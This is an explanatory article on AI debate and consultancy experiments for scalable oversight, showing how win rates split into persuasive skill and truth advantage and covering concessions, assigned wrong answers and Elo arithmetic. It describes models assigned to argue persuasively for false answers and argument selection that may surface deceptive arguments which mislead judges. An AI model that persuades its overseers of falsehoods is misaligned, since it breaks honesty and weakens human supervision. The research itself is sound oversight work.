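# Assigned-position debates: separating persuasive skill from the advantage of arguing for the truth

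## Why debaters are told which answer to defend

An assigned-position debate is an experiment in which two language models, or two people, argue for opposing answers to a question in front of a judge, and the experimenter decides who defends which answer. Researchers developed the design to find out whether people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Because the same model defends right answers on some questions and wrong answers on others, the experimenter can also compare its record on the two sides to estimate how much of its success comes from skill at persuading and how much from defending the right answer.

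In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 debated a question about the science fiction story "The Cool War" before a human judge who had not read it. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells ammunition to two Cuban agents in Stockholm. One copy was told to defend answer A, that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans. The other was told to defend answer B, that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. A is correct, because Pashkov pockets an invoice from the Cubans' room and later drops it in a stolen car, where it incriminates them. Both copies quoted Pashkov's line "We favor any disturbance close to the United States" and the discovery of the invoice, but they drew opposite conclusions. After four rounds, the judge still gave each answer a 50 percent chance of being correct.

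The two copies of GPT-4 are the *debaters*, and the person deciding between them is the *judge*. The judge usually knows less than the debaters, and in this case knew only what they chose to argue and quote. A debater wins when the judge picks its answer, and its *win rate* is the share of its debates it wins.

### What a win rate of 70 percent leaves open

A debater that wins 70 of 100 debates may be a strong arguer that wins 70 percent of the time whichever answer it defends. Or it may win 80 percent of the time with a correct answer and 30 percent with an incorrect one, and have defended the correct answer in 80 of the 100 debates (64 wins plus 6). The two debaters have the same raw win rate, but if each defended correct and incorrect answers equally often, the first would still win 70 percent of the time and the second would win 55 percent. Letting debaters choose their answers would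 make the problem worse, because a well-informed debater will mostly choose correct ones, and its win rate will then combine knowing the answer with arguing for it persuasively.

Truth is also not the only thing that makes an answer easy to defend. In the Pashkov debate the wrong answer has a blunt quotation in its favor, while the case for the right one depends on connecting an invoice, a stolen car and an arrest that come at different points in the story. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, dealt with this by means of a *side swap*. They ran each match, exchanged the two debaters' answers, ran it again and averaged the results. Whatever advantage comes with an answer, each debater gets it once. (They separately reversed the order in which a model judge read the two sides, because model judges tend to favor an answer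 for its position on the page. That second precaution corrects for a fault in the judge and does not require a new debate.)

The averaged win rate can be computed without an answer key. With a key, an experimenter can also compute separate win rates for correct and incorrect assigned answers. The *wrong-side win rate* is a debater's win rate when its assigned answer is incorrect. For the second debater above, it is 30 percent.

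The choice of opponent also matters. Two copies of GPT-4 arguing about Pashkov are in *self-play*, while GPT-4-Turbo arguing against Anthropic's Claude 2.1 would be *cross-play*. In self-play, every win for one copy is a loss for the other, so the model's overall win rate is 50 percent regardless of its skill. Self-play can therefore show how much defending the correct answer helps, but comparing the skill of different debaters requires cross-play.

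### From choosing a side to drawing one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of supervising AI through debate. Irving recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that Christiano had been looking for ways to break a hard question into easier ones that a model could answer honestly, and that debate began as a variant of that scheme. In the game, two agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human picks the winner. The proposal rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

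One of their examples shows why that might hold. Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous limit, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must also be false, and Bob only has to point to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that it would take experiments to find out whether anything similar happens when the subject is messier and the judge is human.

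Irving and colleagues proposed letting the agents choose which answer to defend, even if both chose the same one. They counted this as a strength, since nobody would be explicitly training an agent to deceive. In their experiments, however, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. They reasoned that if the honest player can beat any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would arrive at it without being assigned that role. With human players, they had a more practical reason for drawing sides at random. Two people free to choose might both prefer to tell the truth, which would leave no lie to test.

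The main experiment used images of handwritten digits. OpenAI's public announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives an example in which the image is a 5, Bob argues for 5 and Alice argues for 6. They take turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that sees nothing else. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time, so the liar's wrong-side win rate was 11.1 percent. That is low, given that the liar could try all nine false digits on each image and needed only one to work.

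But the liar had to name its digit before the first pixel was revealed. In a version without that commitment, where any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4 percent. So holding a debater to one answer makes lying harder, independently of the opponent's skill. The players were also search algorithms with full access to the judge, and language models of the time could not have debated in words.

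### People, hidden stories and the lone consultant

Early tests with language were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed judges arguments for one correct and one incorrect answer, followed by a round of counter-arguments. They found that the arguments did not make the judges more accurate. The judges could skim the text for 90 seconds and could not question anyone.

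Michael and colleagues hid the entire story from the judge, who could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. They took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading comprehension questions about long texts, and paired each correct answer with the wrong option that earlier readers had most often marked as the best distractor. They mainly used human debaters, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for more capable AI systems. They assigned the answers at random, reasoning that testing whether a judge can find the truth requires one debater to defend it and the other to defend something false, which only assignment guarantees. They also ranked the debaters on separate leaderboards for defending correct and incorrect answers.

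For comparison, Michael and colleagues introduced *consultancy*, in which a single advocate argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge may ask questions. The consultant has a 50 percent chance of being assigned the wrong answer. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model may learn only to sound right. The even split also keeps the comparison fair. If consultants defended the correct answer 90 percent of the time, a judge could reach 90 percent accuracy by always believing them.

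The split between correct and incorrect sides also needs some care. Khan and colleagues, who later used consultancy with human judges, drew each consultant's side at random, and not every judge got an even mix. A judge who expects half the consultants to be wrong and has just agreed with several in a row has a reason to distrust the next one, regardless of its arguments. The experimenters corrected for the uneven mix afterward by calculating accuracy separately for correct and incorrect consultants and averaging the two.

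The Pashkov question shows how a judge can miss key evidence when a consultant has no opponent. A human consultant defending the wrong answer, B, kept returning to the line about disturbances near the United States. The judge asked what a dishonest debater would use to defend A. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans were arrested, called it a "tough sell," and never brought up the invoice in the stolen car. The judge ended at 60 percent for B but suspected that something was missing. When two people debated the same question, the defender of A produced the invoice, and the judge finished 99 percent sure of the right answer. Michael and colleagues picked this pair of transcripts for the contrast, so it illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of how often it operates.

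The overall figures are less dramatic. Judges were right in 84 percent of human debates and 74 percent of human consultancies, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies, which was not a detectable difference.

### Testing the judge and measuring the arguer

Judges did better with GPT-4 consultants than with human ones (80 percent against 74) at least partly because the GPT-4 of 2023 was bad at arguing for wrong answers, so those figures alone are weak evidence that it was a more trustworthy adviser. Human consultants assigned the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40 percent of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13 percent of the time. When GPT-4 had the correct answer, judges sided with it in 74 percent of cases, which means they were more accurate when it was defending a wrong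 answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches a clumsy lie can tell which answer is wrong, whereas doubts about an honest consultant may never be fully resolved. The samples were small (76 consultancies with GPT-4 and 96 with people), but the gap between 13 and 40 percent is wide.

Assignment therefore serves two purposes, and one experiment can serve both. The first is to test whether judges reach the truth when some of the experts they hear are unreliable. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) made their models argue for the right answer exactly half the time to engineer misalignment, in which a model's aims depart from what its supervisor wants. The second purpose is to measure the arguer. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) had models based on Claude 2 write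 arguments for both answers to each question, and gave the debaters separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. From here on, the subject is measuring the arguer.

The two purposes can conflict, most clearly over *concession*, which means that a debater abandons its assigned answer or admits that the answer is wrong. Giving up a smaller point does not count. For example, the copy of GPT-4 that defended B granted that Pashkov had framed the Cubans, then argued that this only added to the trouble near the United States. It would have conceded if it had said that A was the better answer. The instructions for that experiment allowed debaters to give up smaller points but forbade concession.

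Models do not always follow instructions to defend their assigned answer. Khan and colleagues found that their models, from 2023 and early 2024, often conceded even when told not to. The models conceded much more often when defending the wrong answer, which Khan and colleagues attributed to training that rewards honesty. Small changes in wording also mattered, and rephrasing part of one consultant prompt led to concessions on an extra 3 percent of questions.

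If a debater concedes whenever it is assigned the wrong answer, the judge scores 100 percent accuracy, but the experimenter learns nothing about how that judge would handle a debater that argues hard for a false answer. Khan and colleagues therefore tuned their debaters to win from both sides, without regard to judge accuracy. They also gave both debaters the same instructions apart from the assigned answer. When they tried giving the wrong-side debater tips on deception, accuracy rose, but usually because the debater then admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. Separate instructions might also create differences in style that a judge could learn to spot. Outside the laboratory, where nobody knows the correct answer, nobody could tell which debater should get the instructions for the wrong side.

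Concessions bias a measurement of the arguer in the opposite direction. They lower the wrong-side win rate, and the experimenter has to read the transcripts to tell whether a model argued for a falsehood and failed or declined to argue for it.

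## How win rates are split into skill and truth advantage

Suppose debater A defends the correct answer against debater B on 100 questions and wins 80 of the debates. They then swap sides on the same questions, and A wins 40 while defending the wrong answers. A's side-swapped win rate is the average of the two win rates, 60 percent. Khan and colleagues count one debater as more persuasive than another, before a given judge, when this average is above 50 percent.

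A win rate of 60 percent means little without knowing how good the opponent was. Khan and colleagues therefore converted their win rates to Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If A's rating is $E_A$ and B's is $E_B$, the chance that A wins is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

Debaters with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated debater a 64 percent chance, 200 points gives 76 percent, and 400 points gives 91 percent, or odds of 10 to 1. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the experimenter has to choose a zero point. Khan and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as theirs.

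### A rating for each side

With an answer key, an experimenter can give each debater two ratings: a correct rating $C$ for debates in which it defends the right answer, and an incorrect rating $I$ for debates in which it defends the wrong one. When A is right, B must be wrong, so the formula compares A's correct rating with B's incorrect rating:

$$P(\text{A wins when right}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(I_B - C_A)/400}}$$

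A debater's persuasive skill $S$ is the mean of its two ratings, and its truth advantage $T$ is the difference between them:

$$S = \frac{C + I}{2} \qquad\qquad T = C - I$$

A debater with a correct rating of 150 and an incorrect rating of −50 has a skill of 50 and a truth advantage of 200.

When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the two have the same skill, so the gap between them is the truth advantage, $C - I$. If that advantage is 200 points, the copy defending the right answer wins 76 percent of the time. The judge is correct exactly when that copy wins, so judge accuracy is also 76 percent. If the truth advantage were zero, accuracy would be 50 percent however well the model argued.

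The mean of the two ratings is close but not identical to what Khan and colleagues call a debater's aggregate rating. They fitted that rating to side-swapped win rates, which are percentages averaged before conversion to Elo. A's 60 percent against B converts to a lead of 70 points. The method below converts first and averages afterward, which gives a lead of 85.

### A worked split

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A 50 percent chance has log-odds of 0, higher chances have positive log-odds, and lower ones have negative log-odds. Elo points are log-odds on a different scale, where one unit of log-odds is about 174 points.

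A wins 80 percent of its debates with B when A is right. The odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.39. When A is wrong it wins 40 percent, for odds of 2 to 3 and log-odds of −0.41. Substituting skill and truth advantage into the rating formula gives

$$\text{log-odds when A is right} = (S_A - S_B) + \frac{T_A + T_B}{2}$$

$$\text{log-odds when A is wrong} = (S_A - S_B) - \frac{T_A + T_B}{2}$$

A's lead in skill helps it in both cases, while the truth helps it in one and hurts it in the other. Adding the two lines and halving the result gives the skill gap, (1.39 − 0.41) / 2 = 0.49, or 85 Elo points. Subtracting the second line from the first and halving gives the truth advantage, (1.39 + 0.41) / 2 = 0.90, or 156 points.

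The same steps distinguish a steady debater, which wins 70 percent of the time on either side, from an uneven one, which wins 80 percent of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 30 percent when arguing for the incorrect one. Against the same opponent, the steady debater leads by 147 points of skill, and the match shows no truth advantage. The uneven debater leads by 47 points, and its match shows a truth advantage of 194 points.

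Precise estimates require many debates. If every debate is independent, 100 debates per side give a 95 percent interval of about 0.58 to 1.21 (101 to 210 points) for A and B's truth advantage. The interval for the skill gap is just as wide, so this sample can show that A is the better arguer but not whether its lead is 30 points or 140.

### Why not subtract the percentages?

A wins 40 percentage points more often when it is right. This gap is simpler to report than the truth advantage, but its size depends on how evenly matched the debaters are. In each row of the following table, the truth advantage is 0.90 and only the skill gap changes.

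| Skill gap (log-odds) | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Raw difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 42 points |
| 0.49 | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 2.5 | 97% | 83% | 14 points |

The debater in the bottom row gets as much help from the truth as the one in the top row. But it already wins most debates on the wrong side, so its win rate has little room to rise above 83 percent when it argues for the truth. Raw differences in win rate would therefore suggest that this debater hardly depends on being right. Similarly, if a model improved until its opponents could rarely beat it, the raw difference would shrink even if its truth advantage stayed the same.

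Log-odds also have a weakness when easy and hard questions are pooled. If a self-play debater has no truth advantage on half the questions and an advantage of 2 on the other half, the judge is right 50 percent of the time on the first half and 88 percent on the second, or 69 percent overall. Converting 69 percent to log-odds gives 0.80, although the average advantage is 1. A pooled estimate therefore understates the average whenever questions differ, and two experiments may disagree only because they used different mixtures of questions.

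One remedy is to rate the questions too. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, held tournaments between debating strategies, which were written instructions to a model. They rated persuasion with the same Elo formula as Khan and colleagues. For comparison, they computed a "truth Elo," in which two opposing strategies form a team that succeeds when the judge picks the right answer. The team's opponent in the formula is the question, which has its own difficulty rating. A team rated 200 points above a question has a 76 percent chance of leading the judge to the right answer. Truth Elo accounts for difficulty, but it measures the team's effect on the judge and doesn't split either strategy's success into skill and truth advantage.

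### Whose truth advantage is it?

The 156 points in the worked example are the average of A's and B's truth advantages. A's win rate when it is right depends on both how much A gains from defending the truth and how much B loses from defending a falsehood. Both debaters might have a truth advantage of 156, or A's might be 312 and B's zero. In either case, A would win 80 percent of debates when right and 40 percent when wrong. More debates between A and B would give a more precise estimate of the average, but they could not determine each debater's truth advantage.

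Self-play can separate A's truth advantage from B's. If A debates a copy of itself and the copy assigned the right answer wins 76 percent of the time, A's truth advantage is 200 points. B's must then be 112 points, because the two advantages have to average 156.

A third debater, C, can do the same job if it meets both A and B. Suppose the average truth advantage is 156 points for A and B, 190 for A and C, and 120 for B and C. Then

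$$T_A = 156 + 190 - 120 = 226$$

and the same calculation gives 86 for B and 154 for C. The third debater also provides a check on the method. A's skill lead over B plus B's lead over C should equal A's lead over C, and if it doesn't, either the samples are too small or some debaters do unusually well against particular opponents, which a single skill rating can't represent. The cost is precision. If each pairwise average has a standard error of 28 points, as it would with 100 debates per side, the standard error of A's individual figure is nearly 50.

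Adding more debaters helps separate skill from truth advantage only if at least one debates itself or the pairings include a closed loop with an odd number of debaters, such as a triangle. Suppose four debaters form a ring, where A debates B, B debates C, C debates D and D debates A. Raising the truth advantages of A and C by 50 points and lowering those of B and D by 50 would leave all four pairwise averages unchanged, so no amount of data from the ring could distinguish the two sets of ratings. Khan and colleagues had each of their 20 debaters play only four others, but their schedule contained triangles, including one among three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The 40 pairings, each played both ways, gave them 80 win rates from which to estimate 40 ratings. They chose the ratings that minimized the squared differences between predicted and observed win rates.

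### What goes into a wrong-side win rate

A debater's wrong-side win rate reflects both its persuasive skill and the disadvantage of arguing against the truth. In the second log-odds equation, the wrong-side figure equals the skill gap minus the average truth advantage. A debater can therefore have a low wrong-side win rate because it argues poorly or because the truth is hard to argue against, and the right-side record is needed to tell which.

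The wrong-side win rate also depends on the opponent's skill. A wins 40 percent of its wrong-side debates against B. Against an opponent with 100 more points of skill than B and the same truth advantage, A would win 27 percent, even though it is no less persuasive. In self-play, skill cancels out and the wrong-side win rate is just the judge's error rate, so an excellent debater and a mediocre one could both score 40 percent.

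The choice of wrong answer also affects the result. Khan and colleagues recommend using the most plausible wrong option and found that models struggled to argue persuasively for many of the wrong answers in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. For *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) had to create wrong answers to grade-school math problems, so they told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft at least three per problem and keep the most plausible. They steered it toward conceptual mistakes, such as subtracting the wrong number, because a debater with a calculator was unlikely to add incorrectly. They also told it to discard impossible results, such as a negative height, which a judge could reject without following the reasoning. Keeping such answers would have lowered the wrong side's win rate without any change in the debaters.

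The measured truth advantage includes what judges already know. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, people who saw a question and two possible answers, but not the story or any arguments, chose correctly 60 percent of the time. That is equivalent to starting with a self-play truth advantage of 70 points. Model judges scored 48 percent, so their starting point was about zero. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern from conversations in which GPT-4.5 argued for assigned answers with students. On questions the students had answered confidently, the model persuaded more of them when it was right than when it was wrong. The study found no such advantage on the questions where students were least sure.

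The judge's ability also affects how large the rating gaps are. When Khan and colleagues matched a strengthened version of GPT-3.5-Turbo against the ordinary one, the strengthened version had a win rate of 77 percent with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 64 percent with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge. Those win rates correspond to skill gaps of 214 and 102 Elo points. An Elo rating therefore describes a debater's skill before a particular judge, so ratings from experiments with different judges are not comparable.

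Another factor is the debater's willingness to argue for something false. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that a model may not argue effectively for an incorrect answer, particularly if its training rewarded truthful ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, make a similar objection to consultancy, which can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse.

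Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, argue that a debater's beliefs may matter more than which answer is true. They reason that a debater that sincerely believed a wrong answer could argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the right one. They used the same kind of split on questions with no answer key, rating each model separately for debates in which it defended its prior belief and debates in which it argued against it. In most experiments with an answer key, a capable model's beliefs largely match the correct answers, so a measured truth advantage may partly be an advantage of arguing sincerely.

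### The arithmetic of concession

Unwillingness is easiest to quantify when the debater concedes outright. Take a model in self-play that wins 40 percent of its wrong-side debates when it actually argues. The copy with the right answer wins the other 60 percent, which gives a truth advantage of 0.41 in log-odds, or 70 Elo points. Now suppose that the model concedes 20 percent of the time when it is on the wrong side, and that a debater that concedes always loses. It argues in the remaining 80 percent and wins 40 percent of those, so its wrong-side win rate is

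$$0.80 \times 0.40 = 0.32$$

The copy with the right answer now wins 68 percent of the time, and the apparent truth advantage nearly doubles to 0.75, or 131 points, although the model's arguments are no weaker and the judge is no better at spotting their flaws. The apparent advantage would be 1.39 (241 points) if the model conceded half the time, and infinite if it always conceded.

In cross-play, one debater's concessions distort the other's ratings. Suppose A and B are equally skilled, and without concessions each would win 40 percent of its debates against the other when arguing the wrong side. If only B concedes, and does so in 20 percent of the debates where it is wrong, A wins 68 percent of its debates when right and 40 percent when wrong. B's concessions alone then give A an apparent lead of 30 rating points in skill and raise the average truth advantage from 70 to 101 points.

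Leaving out the debates with concessions doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model probably concedes most often when the wrong answer is hardest to defend. The remaining debates would then be those where the wrong answer was easier to defend, so the truth advantage would come out too low. The two calculations can still serve as limits. If the self-play model had argued in the debates it conceded, it would presumably have won between none of them and the usual 40 percent. Its wrong-side win rate would then lie between 32 and 40 percent, and its truth advantage between 0.41 and 0.75. Readers can calculate that range only if the experimenter publishes the concession rate along with the overall win rate.

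### Scoring the rules of the debate

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a similar subtraction for a different purpose. They want to compare methods of supervising AI, such as debate and consultancy, by how strongly each one rewards a model for telling the truth. Their measure, the agent score difference, is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

Here $p_\top$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and $p_\bot$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for it. If a judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. The probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations.

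When two copies of a model debate simultaneously, the judge's probabilities for the two sides add up to 1, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy is being scored. The agent score difference is then the log-odds the judge gives the correct answer. It is the counterpart of the self-play truth advantage, calculated from the judge's stated probabilities instead of the share of debates won. A judge who gives the correct answer a probability of 0.76 produces a difference of 1.15, which is 200 Elo points. In consultancy, the agent score difference no longer matches the difference in log-odds. If the judge gives the consultant's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the agent score difference is 0.29, while subtracting log-odds would give 0.98. The 0.29 is the extra reward a model would earn by being truthful if its training reward were the logarithm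 of the judge's belief.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer the agent score difference to judge accuracy because a judge who believes everything can be highly accurate if the model mostly chooses correct answers. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its answers on a sample of math problems, it chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time. The agent score difference for a judge who believes everything is zero, because that judge would believe a lie just as readily.

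The expected agent score, a counterpart to persuasive skill, is the average of $\log p_\top$ and $\log p_\bot$, weighted by how often the model argues for each answer. Equal weights reproduce random assignment. The weights can also depend on the reward, so that the model argues for the truth more often when the reward for doing so is higher. In one version of the formula, the model argues for the truth 57 percent of the time when $\log p_\top$ exceeds $\log p_\bot$ by 0.29.

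For their own experiment they replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which penalize squared errors and can't become infinite. Their formula simplifies to $2(p_\top - p_\bot)$, a raw difference of the kind that shrinks near the ceiling. On 100 math problems, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as judge, four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 out of a possible 2. Consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Without hearing any argument, the judge scored 1.24, which means it gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81 percent. Debate raised that to about 85 percent, a modest gain on problems the judge could mostly solve. The low scores for consultancy suggest that questioning a lone advocate left this judge worse at telling truth from falsehood than if it had heard nothing.

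Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their measure works only if models can imitate a dishonest agent reasonably well. Concessions inflate this measure, as they do the truth advantage. Suppose the model in the example above concedes one wrong answer in ten, and the judge's belief in that answer drops from 0.6 to 0.01. The average difference in logarithms rises from 0.29 to 0.70, and the Brier version from 0.40 to 0.52. The supervision method would appear to reward honesty more strongly because the model playing the dishonest agent sometimes conceded.

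## The 2024 tournament that rated debaters on right and wrong answers separately

Between December 18 and 29, 2023, Khan and colleagues matched 20 debaters against one another and rated each one separately on defending right answers and defending wrong answers. They published the results in July 2024 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Later experiments copied much of the design. Reedi and colleagues, for example, used questions from the same collection, swapped sides in the same way and measured judge accuracy in self-play.

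Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can now rerun the tournament with the same debaters. Anthropic retired Claude 2.1 on July 21, 2025, according to its *model deprecations* page. OpenAI shut off the version of GPT-4-Turbo used in the tournament on March 26, 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its developer forum.

### The stories and the rules

Khan and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading comprehension collection that Michael and colleagues had used. The median story is about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. Khan and colleagues used a question only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and fewer than half of those given 45 seconds had. Each question therefore had a clear right answer, but finding it took careful reading. The opposing answer was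 the best distractor, as in the earlier study.

One question asks who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters of a story. Both answers say she is Eddie's friend and neighbor and goes on a hike with him. In the correct answer, they look for radioactive minerals, find none and have lunch. In the wrong answer, Eddie teaches her about isotopes along the way. The debater defending the wrong answer quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. Its opponent replied that the explanation comes from a conversation at dinner, well after the hike.

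A program compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labeled it verified or unverified. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. A verified quotation appears in the story but may not support the debater's claim. In the debate about Teena, the judge needed the opponent to explain where Eddie's words came from.

Each debate lasted three rounds, which gave the debaters time to present a case, attack the opponent's case and defend their own. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so neither could answer an argument until the following round. The shared instructions included the advice that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty." Debaters could plan in a private scratchpad that neither the judge nor the opponent saw. The target length was 100 words per argument, and the experimenters rejected drafts shorter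 than 70 or longer than 150.

Model judges read each transcript with the answers in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes changed its verdict when the order changed, and in some of those cases it remained more than 98 percent confident.

### Twenty debaters from four models

The tournament needed debaters of widely varying ability, but Khan and colleagues had only four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. They made stronger versions of these models with two techniques that require no retraining.

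In *best-of-N sampling*, a debater writes N versions of its argument and another model, in this case GPT-4-Turbo, picks the most persuasive. Like the judge, GPT-4-Turbo had no access to the story. It compared each version with a stock reply from the opponent ("My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong") and gave a probability to the debater's answer. The version that produced the highest probability was chosen. In one example, the debater was arguing that a narrator did not regard a suspected con man named Gorb as a hero. One version of the argument earned a probability of 99.98 percent and another about 95 percent. The procedure selects the argument that most persuades GPT-4-Turbo, whether or not the debater's answer is correct.

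In *critique-and-refinement*, a critic that has read the story writes several critiques of an argument, often suggesting better quotations. A model picks the most helpful critique, and the debater rewrites its argument in response.

They varied these techniques to make seven debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, seven from Claude 2.1 and five from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and added an unmodified Claude 1.3. The 20 debaters competed in a Swiss tournament, which in each round pairs players that have similar records and haven't met before. This required 40 pairings, compared with 190 if every debater had met every other. Each pairing covered 291 questions argued from both sides, for a total of about 23,000 debates, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

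The underlying model made the most difference to a debater's success. GPT-3.5-Turbo won only 42 percent of its debates against an unmodified Claude 2.1, even when it could choose from 16 versions of each argument. Sampling more versions from the same model helped up to a point. Claude 2.1 with four versions won 60 percent of the time against Claude 2.1 with one, but GPT-4-Turbo did no better with 32 versions than with 16. Critique-and-refinement helped less. GPT-4-Turbo with four sampled versions won 57 percent of the time against GPT-4-Turbo with a choice of 16 critiques.

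### Stronger debaters gained more from being right

The debaters had higher ratings for defending correct answers than for defending incorrect ones, and this truth advantage was larger among more persuasive debaters, as measured by their overall ratings.

Best-of-N sampling selects the more persuasive arguments on both sides, and GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities varied much more across the wrong side's candidate arguments than across the right side's. Discarding the weak candidates could therefore have helped the wrong side more, which would have made judges less accurate.

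To check the result, Khan and colleagues had the debaters argue against copies of themselves on 400 questions not used in the tournament. Judge accuracy in these self-play debates reflects only truth advantage, and it was again higher for debaters with higher tournament ratings. When GPT-4-Turbo debated itself with 16 versions of each argument, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 75.6 percent of the time, which corresponds to a truth advantage of 196 Elo points. With access to the story, the judge was right 92.5 percent of the time.

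The pattern also held when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts, although both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo. But GPT-4-Turbo had also selected the arguments it judged. When the experimenters instead selected arguments with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained as a chat assistant, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate and the link between rating and accuracy weakened. Some of the benefit of sampling therefore seems to have come from matching the judge's preferences.

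The trend also rests on fewer than 20 independent cases, because all the debaters were variants of four models from two companies. Khan and colleagues describe the self-play result as weak evidence that debate would favor the truth if both sides argued as well as possible. They only selected among arguments and did not train the debaters to win, which would put more pressure on the debaters to find whatever persuades the judge.

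Quotations may explain part of the trend. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often repeated quotations or made them up. Searching the story well should help a debater more when it has the right answer, because there is more genuine evidence to find.

### Two matches worked through

The appendix lists only one win rate per pairing, already averaged over the two sides, so the truth advantage has to come from self-play.

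Take GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 2.1, each with 16 versions of every argument. GPT-4-Turbo won 53.5 percent of the debates. Converting that figure directly to Elo gives it a lead of 24 points in overall rating. To recover the separate win rates, assume that the average truth advantage of the pair is 196 points, or 1.13 in log-odds, which is GPT-4-Turbo's figure from self-play. If $s$ is the skill gap in log-odds, the average of the two win rates has to be 53.5 percent:

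$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+1.13)}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-1.13)}}\right] = 0.535$$

The solution is $s = 0.19$, or 33 Elo points. At that value, GPT-4-Turbo would win 79 percent of its debates when assigned the right answer and 28 percent when assigned the wrong one. In this match, the assigned answer mattered far more than which model argued for it.

The assumption is rough, since Claude 2.1 may have had a different truth advantage. If Claude's was 100 points lower, the pair's average would be 146 points, and GPT-4-Turbo would win 73 percent of the time when right and 34 percent when wrong, which would lead to the same conclusion.

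The results differ when the debaters are badly mismatched. GPT-4-Turbo with 32 versions won 81.9 percent of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo with eight. The table shows the same calculation for both matches, again assuming an average truth advantage of 196 points.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Published win rate | Estimated skill gap | Wins when right | Wins when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, 16 versions | 53.5% | 33 points | 79% | 28% |
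| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 8 versions | 81.9% | 331 points | 95% | 68% |

GPT-4-Turbo would win about two-thirds of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo when defending the wrong answer. It would win even more if the truth advantage were smaller, which is likely when one debater is so weak. Debaters' skill therefore helps judges only if the side with the right answer is reasonably well matched with its opponent. Self-play ensures this by using the same model for both sides.

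### Better consultants made judges less accurate

Khan and colleagues also used the models as consultants. The consultants could write 300 words per round, twice a debater's limit, so that judges read about the same amount of text in both formats. When GPT-4-Turbo was the consultant and generated 16 versions of each argument, model judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in debate.

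Making the consultants more persuasive made the judges less accurate. As the number of versions to select from increased, consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat training had already made the models good at arguing for the truth and poor at arguing for falsehoods. Selection would then have more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers, perhaps by finding deceptive ones.

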